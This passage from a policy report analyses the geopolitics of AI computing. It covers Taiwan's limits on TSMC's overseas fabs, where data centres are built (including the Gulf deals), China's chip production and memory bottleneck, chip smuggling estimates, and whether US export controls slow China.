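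Taiwan reviews large overseas investments by its chipmakers. For years it expected their foreign fabs to stay at least one process generation behind those at home. In late 2025 officials described a stricter rule, called N-2, that would keep foreign fabs two generations behind. A law passed that year gave the government clearer powers to refuse investments that could harm national security.

The effect depends on how officials count generations. TSMC's newest node in volume production is 2 nanometres. The 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre chips TSMC now makes in Arizona, is two full nodes behind that. The 3-nanometre fab due in 2027 would be only one full node behind until TSMC introduces its 1.4-nanometre process in 2028. It could still comply if officials counted A16, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation.

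The rule may change little in practice, because TSMC already has technical reasons to start new nodes in Taiwan. New nodes have arrived every two to three years, so the five-year delay for 3-nanometre chips in Arizona is already close to two generations. The rule would matter more if Washington offered enough money, or threatened high enough tariffs, to make TSMC bring a new node to Arizona early. Taiwan would then have a legal reason to refuse, which TSMC could cite in negotiations.

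Many Taiwanese fear that moving production abroad will weaken the "silicon shield". Taiwan's chip factories are supposed to give Washington a reason to defend the island and make China, which also needs them, less willing to attack. When TSMC raised its US investment commitment in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of handing over the company as a protection fee. President Lai Ching-te replied that Washington had not pressed Taiwan to agree, and TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the expansion to customer demand.

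TSMC's plans give a rough idea of how much of the shield would remain. Before the July increase, the company expected Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the site was complete. If TSMC kept 90% of the world market for such chips and made the other 70% of its output in Taiwan, the island would still supply about 63% of the market. By the earlier formula for substitution between suppliers, losing that share would raise the cost of chips 2.7-fold, compared with tenfold for a loss of 90%. America would still be badly hurt, but many more chips would remain available.

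TSMC's Arizona fabs are useful to the United States because they would reduce the damage from losing Taiwan. Some Taiwanese oppose them for the same reason, fearing that the US would then have less reason to protect the island. Subsidies can offset TSMC's higher costs in Arizona, but not any loss of protection for Taiwan.

The shield may be weaker than its supporters believe. Chips are only one of several American interests in Taiwan, and a Chinese government that wanted the island badly enough might accept the economic damage. American export controls have also reduced what China would lose, since TSMC can no longer make the most advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. On the other hand, the Arizona fabs still rely on Taiwan for new processes, experienced engineers and packaging. They could keep making existing chips during a blockade, but they would struggle to move to the next node.

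## Counts of data centres: whether computing moves abroad

Companies can build data centres much faster than fabs, and in many more places. OpenAI took thirteen months to power up the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026), while a new fab takes three to four years. A data centre doesn't need chemical suppliers and process engineers nearby, because its most valuable parts arrive as finished servers. Many governments can offer the land, electricity, permits and money it needs, so a subsidy race could move data centres more easily than most other parts of the AI supply chain. However, the chips often require a US licence, which those governments can't grant.

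### Speed, electricity and subsidies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. It covers twelve years of costs, taxes and revenue, with early income weighted more heavily than late income. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

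| Change at the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543m |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441m |
| Opening six months late | $353m |
| No state tax incentives | $338m |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172m |

Delay costs so much because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Most other differences between countries are small by comparison. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the capital cost, and their price is similar everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little.

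The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with a value 3.5% above that of the second-placed United States, and Germany ranked last. The order closely follows the time from project approval to first operation, which is about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The model's listed inputs do not include export licences, so the Emirates' first place assumes that data centres there can get the chips.

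Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that subsidies have to be very large to make much difference, but their figures support a weaker claim. The tax breaks that American states already give are worth almost as much as opening six months earlier, and almost as much as the Emirates' whole advantage (3.5% of $10 billion, or $350 million). A subsidy of that size would not make up for a German site opening eighteen months late, but it could easily decide between two places that build at the same speed.

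The model also casts some doubt on technology companies' warning that a tariff on servers would drive data centres abroad. A 20% tariff costs about as much as a three-month delay, which might tip a close decision towards Abu Dhabi but would not by itself explain a mass departure.

### Where the chips are

Companies rarely publish the location of their AI chips, so researchers have to estimate it. The newest count, a database Epoch AI released in October 2026, combines customs records of chip imports with estimates of China's own production. Trade records are unusually informative here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power companies have added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China made itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined.

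The American share grew from 60–63% in 2022–24 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures given in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. If American companies were moving most of their new computing abroad, this share would have fallen.

Deliveries to other countries can grow rapidly even as the American share rises. If worldwide deliveries doubled in a year while the share going outside the United States fell from 38% to 28%, those countries would receive nearly 50% more than the year before. The rising American share therefore counts against the claim that computing is leaving the United States, but not against the claim that some of the computing that went abroad could have gone to the United States.

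Epoch AI weights chips by computing power, which matters because China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many were weaker models. Researchers usually convert chips to "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. This method ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Older counts give similar American shares. In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known large clusters, China had 14% and the European Union had less than 5%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because the list includes only systems that Epoch AI could verify. Counts of buildings are cruder, because they give a small server hall the same weight as Abilene. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States,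 more than ten times as many as in any other country.

### Owners and users

Computing can take place in one country and belong to a company based in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found this split throughout the supply chain. Swiss-based companies, for example, hold nine of the positions they recorded, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither being home to the company nor hosting the activity gives a government control by itself.

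The host government can tax a data centre, inspect it and, in a crisis, seize it or cut off its power. The owner decides which customers to serve and when to replace the chips. The user gets the trained model, which may matter most for security and is harder to observe than the site or its owner.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers the second group. Using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, it finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, so the database cannot show who trains which models. It also leaves out smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of AI capacity, uses a figure from the same database of about 11% for the Chinese share, measured by electrical power.

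| What researchers count | Period | United States | China | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power added | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Owners and users |
| Known large clusters | 2025 | About 75% | 14% | Clusters that nobody has reported |
| Computing by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | About 11% | Location, users and smuggled chips |
| Data-centre buildings | 2026 report | 5,427 | Under a tenth of the US number | Size, and whether there are AI chips inside |

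American companies' share of ownership nearly matches America's share of location, but this is a coincidence. A Microsoft server in Norway counts only towards American ownership, while a server in the United States that belongs to an Abu Dhabi company counts only towards American location. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that runs AI systems for governments, is installing 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States and plans to reach 16,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). The same expansion brings 28 racks of a newer Nvidia system to the Emirates, or about 2,000 chips at 72 a rack.

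### What the Gulf has planned and built

The Gulf is the main test of whether a rich outside bidder can attract AI computing. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for $30 billion.

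The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the full plan, were due in 2026. In late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, could reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts in 2034, but the credit-rating agency S&P expects most Saudi capacity to arrive towards the end of the decade.

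S&P forecasts that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia will together add 2 to 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, which would be less than 2% of the world's total, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026). S&P expects the United States and Canada to provide 70% of new capacity over the same period. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of planned projects in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, and S&P's forecast for 2030 is at most about a third of that total.

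The Emirates offers state-financed power stations as well as cheap energy. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres took 3. A 1-gigawatt cluster running at full load for a year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, nearly three times as much as all the country's data centres used in 2025. The 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44, equal to a quarter of that year's national consumption, so the state has to add generating capacity. It is financing a solar and battery project that should deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. Together these would meet less than half of the campus's demand even if all their power went there.

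The Emirates can build quickly because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. An American developer may have to negotiate with several utilities, a regional grid operator, landowners and local governments. American companies have kept up mainly by installing gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without these turbines American timelines would look more like Germany's. Large turbines are now scarce, and GE Vernova, a leading maker, has sold its production through 2028.

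### The terms of the American deals

The Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The White House said in May 2025 that the Emirates would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. It also said the Emirates would bring its security rules closer to American ones, with protections against chips being diverted.

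The Commerce Department turned these promises into licences in stages. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Abilene site runs about 100,000 similar chips on roughly 200 megawatts, so 35,000 would need perhaps 70 megawatts. That is about a third of the power planned for Stargate UAE's first stage and less than 2% of that planned for the full campus. Both companies need many more approvals as they build, and Washington can withhold them if it dislikes how they guard the chips or whom they serve.

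The investment promise may add less American capacity than its size suggests. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing this year and have more trouble finding electricity than money. If Abu Dhabi pays for a Texas data centre that OpenAI would otherwise have financed from another source, the promise changes who owns the site without adding to computing capacity in Texas.

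### Did subsidies bring the projects to Abu Dhabi?

The Emirates had cheap energy and large state funds long before 2025. The big American campus project there came within days of Washington's decision to drop the AI Diffusion rule and its caps on chip purchases. The timing suggests that the campus was possible only with chip licences, although growing demand for computing and longer waits for electricity in the United States made it more attractive at that moment.

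Subsidies are harder to rule out than the timing suggests, because Gulf governments rarely pay them as grants. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain. If such an investor accepts a 5% return where a private one would demand 10%, the difference works like a subsidy but doesn't appear in any subsidy programme. Electricity sold by a state utility below its full cost would have the same effect. Neither government publishes enough for outsiders to calculate the size of these benefits.

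Construction costs give the Gulf a small advantage at most. The Khaleej Times article reports forecast averages of $11 million a megawatt in the Emirates, $12 million in Europe and $13 million in both Saudi Arabia and North America. Building a 100-megawatt site in the Emirates rather than North America would therefore save about $200 million, which is worth about as much as opening three or four months earlier.

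Across countries, power, permits and licences explain the pattern better than subsidies do. The Gulf has offered energy and capital on a scale few governments could match, yet the American share of new computing has risen since the deals. But a government that orders its utilities to serve data centres first also intervenes in the market, and other customers may be worse off as a result.

The war with Iran has shown that the choice of where to build data centres can depend on security as well as money. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Unnamed sources told Reuters that officials now plan to spread the project's later phases over several sites, add air defences and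 put some facilities underground. Each site will need its own grid connection and backup power, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war could affect the Emirates' ranking. After a short war, with a six-month delay and higher insurance and shipping costs, a site there would be worth 1.7% less than an American one. After a prolonged war, it would be worth 7.8% less, and the country would fall to sixth place. Abu Dhabi would then have to offer a subsidy of about $780 million per 100 megawatts to match the United States. The researchers describe these estimates as highly uncertain.

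### The argument over offshoring

Critics of the Gulf deals, including leading Senate Democrats, argued in 2025 that the United States was sending abroad the computing its lead depended on. Chips were scarce, so each one that went to Abu Dhabi was one fewer for an American data centre. The Gulf monarchies might also let Chinese companies use the chips, or use their position as hosts to demand concessions from Washington. Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply the point about leverage to host countries in general, which they compare to the oil exporters of OPEC. They argue that a country with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing could do real damage by credibly threatening to switch it off.

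The Trump administration and its supporters replied that other countries would build data centres anyway, and that the United States should want them to run on American technology. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the technology ecosystem with the most developers and users tends to win. Supporters also point out that the United States is short of power. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections, and supporters argue that a company that cannot get electricity in Virginia loses nothing by using chips in Abu Dhabi.

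The counts so far support the administration's position on scale. Hosting two per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 would not make the Gulf the centre of AI, and would give the host countries little leverage. The concern would be more serious if the Emirati and Saudi plans went ahead in full, or if a single American developer came to depend on Abu Dhabi for much of its training.

The deals may plausibly bind partners to American technology, but that is harder to test. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a host that wants to stay competitive has to keep asking Washington for licences. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that the Emirates, India and Singapore all objected to being treated as second-class customers in the middle tier of the Diffusion rule. All three have since signed both Pax Silica declarations. However, they might have bought American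 chips even without special terms, since China has trouble making enough advanced chips for itself.

The power shortage is a stronger argument for building abroad in general than for building in the Gulf. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States behind Finland, Canada and India as well as the Emirates. Finland and Canada have cheap power and cool climates, and they raise fewer worries about chip diversion or missile attack, but they take longer than the Emirates to connect a new site. A company that needs capacity next year may reasonably prefer Abu Dhabi, while a government planning for the next twenty years might prefer to help Finland build its grid.

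Counts of data centres cannot show where a Gulf data centre would have been built without the deals. If OpenAI would otherwise have built the same capacity in Texas, the critics are right that the United States lost it. But if Texas had no spare electricity, the United States lost much less, and American companies gained computing capacity they could not have had at home.

### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

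An American-owned data centre in a friendly country can still serve a Chinese developer. If a company in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Epoch AI's import figures count them in Malaysia and the ownership data count them under their owner, so neither source includes them in China's total. China's share of use is therefore higher than the 10% or 11% in those counts, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much higher.

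ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is one of the few estimates of China's computing power that include rented chips. It adds up Chinese production, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies can access abroad, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article estimated the total from what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same number. The 2.8 million would be about 16% of Stanford HAI's worldwide total of 17.1 million.

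The two articles agree, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude and names overseas rentals and smuggling as the largest unknowns. The gap between 16% and 10% could reflect hidden Chinese computing or different dates and methods.

The best-known individual case is Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a commentator's survey, mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Even if they are true, the training did not necessarily breach export controls, because renting restricted chips abroad was generally legal until the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026.

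One disputed accusation is also weak evidence about Chinese companies in general. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, run their own large data centres and may depend less on foreign providers. In April 2026 ChinaTalk called for the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers, because otherwise even US officials would not know how much computing Chinese companies rent.

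## Production and trade data: whether the controls slow China

Export controls on AI chips achieve their security goal if China has fewer and weaker chips than it would have had without them, for long enough to matter. Researchers can estimate how many chips China has and how good they are, but they can only infer what it would have had otherwise. A three-year delay would matter a great deal if the decisive advances in AI come before 2030, but much less if they take several decades.

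### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Most of the AI chips made in China are Ascend chips, designed by Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That is about a quarter of the number Nvidia produces, but the difference in computing power is far larger.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
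| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's computing output is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's range. McGuire estimated 4% for 2026 in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), generously assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI's newer figures support his estimate of the gap.

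The national gap is smaller because Cambricon and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, and China owns many foreign chips. The research firm Bernstein put China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of the American level, according to 世界新聞網's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026).

For training, Huawei's chips are probably worse than these figures suggest, because its software is less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast memory can supply data, and Huawei's chips compare somewhat better on that measure.

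Satellite images offer a rough check on the production and trade data. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### The gap that the rules create

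*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with the best that Nvidia could legally sell to China, using TPP, the speed score in the export rules. Nvidia's B300 scores about 56,000 and the H20 scores 2,368, so under the rules in force during 2025 the gap was 23.6 times. Once the administration agreed to allow sales of the H200, which scores about 15,800, the gap fell to 3.54 times. Per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57.

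These ratios describe what the law allows. They assume that nobody smuggles chips and that no company outside American jurisdiction sells a comparable one, and both assumptions are false. Chinese companies can buy Huawei's Ascend 950, and the B300 is only about 7 times as fast on paper, so 23.6 overstates a Chinese buyer's disadvantage. The 3.54 ratio understates it for now, because Nvidia has halted H200 shipments to China. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia's next generation arrives.

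### Advanced chips from older machines

Huawei depends on the foundry SMIC, which has no EUV machines. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that the smallest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The aperture measures how much light the lens collects, and *k* cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. For EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres.

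A line and the gap beside it therefore take up at least 72 nanometres with DUV, whereas some in TSMC's 5-nanometre process take up only 28. (Node names no longer correspond to any real dimension.) SMIC gets round the limit by repeated patterning. It prints a line, coats both sides with a thin film and removes the original line, which leaves two narrow walls. Repeating the process turns each printed line into four, so the spacing could in theory shrink to 18 nanometres.

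Each round adds steps for coating, etching and alignment, and every step can ruin some dies. If each extra step spoiled 1% of them, 69 extra steps would halve the yield. Industry insiders put the yield of this approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times. The table shows the effect on cost, using invented wafer prices and dies about the size of the Ascend 950's.

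| | With EUV | With repeated DUV patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wafer | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Dies on the wafer | 140 | 140 |
| Yield | 80% | 40% |
| Working dies | 112 | 56 |
| Cost per working die | $89 | $232 |

Each working die costs 2.6 times as much, but the extra cost of the two dies in an Ascend 950 is under $300, on a chip that may sell for around $20,000. Low yield would hurt a maker of cheap phone chips much more than it hurts Huawei.

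Because of its low yield, SMIC also needs twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 3,200 wafers a month at 56 working dies a wafer. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and lower estimates for China are about 30,000. Wafer supply therefore does not limit Huawei's output this year unless the true yield is far below 40%, although phones and other products also need capacity on the same production lines.

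DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagrees. He told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind and that the main constraint until 2028 is advanced manufacturing capacity. JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to make from the start of the wafer, compared with three months at similar TSMC nodes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*.

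The lack of EUV affects the quality of the chips more clearly than their number. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 40% of 400-square-millimetre dies are usable, only about 22% of 665-square-millimetre dies would be at the same defect density. Huawei's previous chip used two dies of the larger size, many of them reportedly from TSMC. Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres for the 950, which relies much more on SMIC.

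### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI calculated its figure of 1.5 million chips from the memory available for them.

| Ascend chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the controls |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
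| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only about one chip in six. Huawei accepts slower memory in half of all the chips and sells those mainly for processing users' prompts, a task that depends less on memory speed.

China bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the months before the US controls on memory took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. Huawei also obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC through an intermediary in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US export controls. Chinese chip production in 2025 therefore relied heavily on foreign parts, and the memory controls are only now having their full effect, two years after Washington announced them.

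CXMT is expanding its HBM production fast, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to perhaps 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, its estimated memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in calculation per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so its total advantage is still about 100 times.

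Large-scale smuggling would not close that gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, for over $40 billion, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Forecasts for 2030 are less certain. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or up to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

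Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that weaker chips need not hold China back. He said AI work can run on many chips in parallel and China has plenty of cheap energy, so a Chinese company could connect four or ten times as many chips. He also said China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that such a figure would include car and washing machine chips, which are useless for training a model.

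Huang's point about parallel computing is stronger. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, whereas Nvidia connects 72 on its fastest network. Links between distant chips may become congested, but good software could reduce the problem. Huawei's system would still need many more chips than Nvidia's, and Huawei does not have the memory to make them.

### Machines in Chinese fabs

By one estimate that Hindustan Times cites, the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Some make advanced chips, but many make ordinary ones for cars and consumer electronics.

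Buyers hurried to get machines before the Dutch controls tightened. China imported $2.58 billion worth of ASML lithography machines in the first seven months of 2023, more than ASML had forecast for the full year (Shen, *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*). The Dutch licence requirement began that September, but ASML could use its existing licences until the end of December (Wu, 2023). In November, China imported ten times as much chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, by value, as it had a year earlier.

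More than half of the 340 machines have arrived since 2023, so the rush accounts for less of the stock than one might expect. The Dutch rules still allowed sales of many older models, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. The controls kept EUV machines out of China, but China has still built up a large stock of the machines that SMIC uses instead. The MATCH Act is meant to close that gap.

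Chinese toolmakers are growing too. Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That share covers all types of tools, but Chinese firms are much further behind in lithography. ASML has 98.7% of the world market for immersion DUV machines, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

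A state-backed company in Shanghai has reportedly begun to mass-produce China's first immersion DUV machines. TrendForce (2026) reports that the company is targeting about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with some critical parts from Japan. Capacity calculates that five machines would be about 3.8% of ASML's planned capacity for the year. Chip companies will also need time to test whether the machines are accurate and reliable enough for advanced work.

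An EUV machine is much harder to build. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source confirmed 2025 reports that Huawei was about to produce one. Analysts cited by 世界新聞網 think China will need at least ten years to match the present technology, and the most pessimistic say fifty. These forecasts are based on little evidence, because only ASML has ever succeeded in building the machines.

### Smuggled chips

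Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines the results of two methods and has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One way to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China is to start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which together involve nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those allegations may be wrong, some of the chips may never have reached China, and other schemes remain undiscovered. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases did arrive, and investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they find a tenth, and under 190,000 if they find four fifths. Nobody knows the detection rate, so Epoch AI based its central guess partly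 on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other method estimates the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by what each sells in a year. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used it in a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate their stock or several may advertise the same chips. The paper's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

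ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are close, but ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the CNAS paper, and Epoch AI used the same paper's assumptions for its resale estimate. So all three would be wrong if the typical seller were much larger or smaller than Grunewald and Fist assumed.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest American smuggling case. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each country classifies goods in transit, and these figures cover only one route. But a gap this large makes a very low total for smuggled chips hard to believe.

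The largest case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment concerned orders worth $2.5 billion from a company in South-East Asia, and prosecutors said servers worth at least $510 million went on to China. Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, said the alleged conduct broke its rules. Hart (2026) reports in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* that one of the company's contractors was convicted.

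On 1 October the authorities arrested a Californian business owner over servers worth more than $300 million, which they say went to China in 2023 and 2024. Taiwanese prosecutors had indicted nine people the month before, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. These cases may deter others, but they came one to three years after the shipments, and by then the buyers had probably got much of their use out of the chips.

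Smuggling has weakened the controls but has not cancelled them out. Smugglers may have supplied China with more AI chips than foreign companies sold it legally. ChinaTalk estimates those legal sales at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Yet Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled over two years is less than 3% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

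Supporters of the controls say that they deprive Chinese developers of computing power. If they are right, chips in China should be scarce and expensive, and Chinese designers should struggle to improve them. All three have happened. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price. The price of the Ascend 950PR has risen by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China. According to McGuire, both versions of the Ascend 950 have a lower TPP than the earlier 910C.

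Critics say the controls give China a protected market in which to build its own industry. They expect Chinese suppliers to gain sales, experience and better software, and this has happened. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

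The two accounts conflict less than the debate suggests, because one concerns China's self-sufficiency in chips and the other its total computing power. A country that needed ten million chips but could get only one million, all made at home, would be self-sufficient and still very short of computing power. Huawei's sales figures show that it has replaced Nvidia in China, but not that Chinese developers have as much computing power as they would have had with Nvidia's chips.

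Beijing has also contributed to Huawei's growth. Officials have privately told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly called those who refuse domestic chips traitors. In December 2025, McGuire thought China was refusing the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the H200, but by May none had arrived. It now seems more likely that Beijing wants to protect Huawei's market even if that means a chip shortage.

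This weakens the case for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology, since a government that intends to replace the chips can limit purchases. Sales would still help Chinese developers in the meantime. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. At roughly one H100-equivalent each, they would more than double the supply China can expect from Huawei this year.

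Nobody can observe how many chips China would have without the controls, but Nvidia's earlier sales allow a crude comparison. Before the controls began, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If China still took a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's production, plus smuggling at the level Epoch AI estimates for 2025 (480,000), comes to about 1.4 million. By this comparison, the controls and Beijing's response have cut China's supply by more than two thirds. The comparison excludes chips from other Chinese designers and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

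The true effect could be larger, because Huawei could have kept using TSMC and Korean memory without the controls. It could be smaller if Beijing would have favoured Chinese chips anyway. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, so critics cannot attribute all of its chip industry's growth to the controls. But no one can tell how much more slowly SMIC and CXMT would have developed if Chinese customers had been free to buy the best foreign products.

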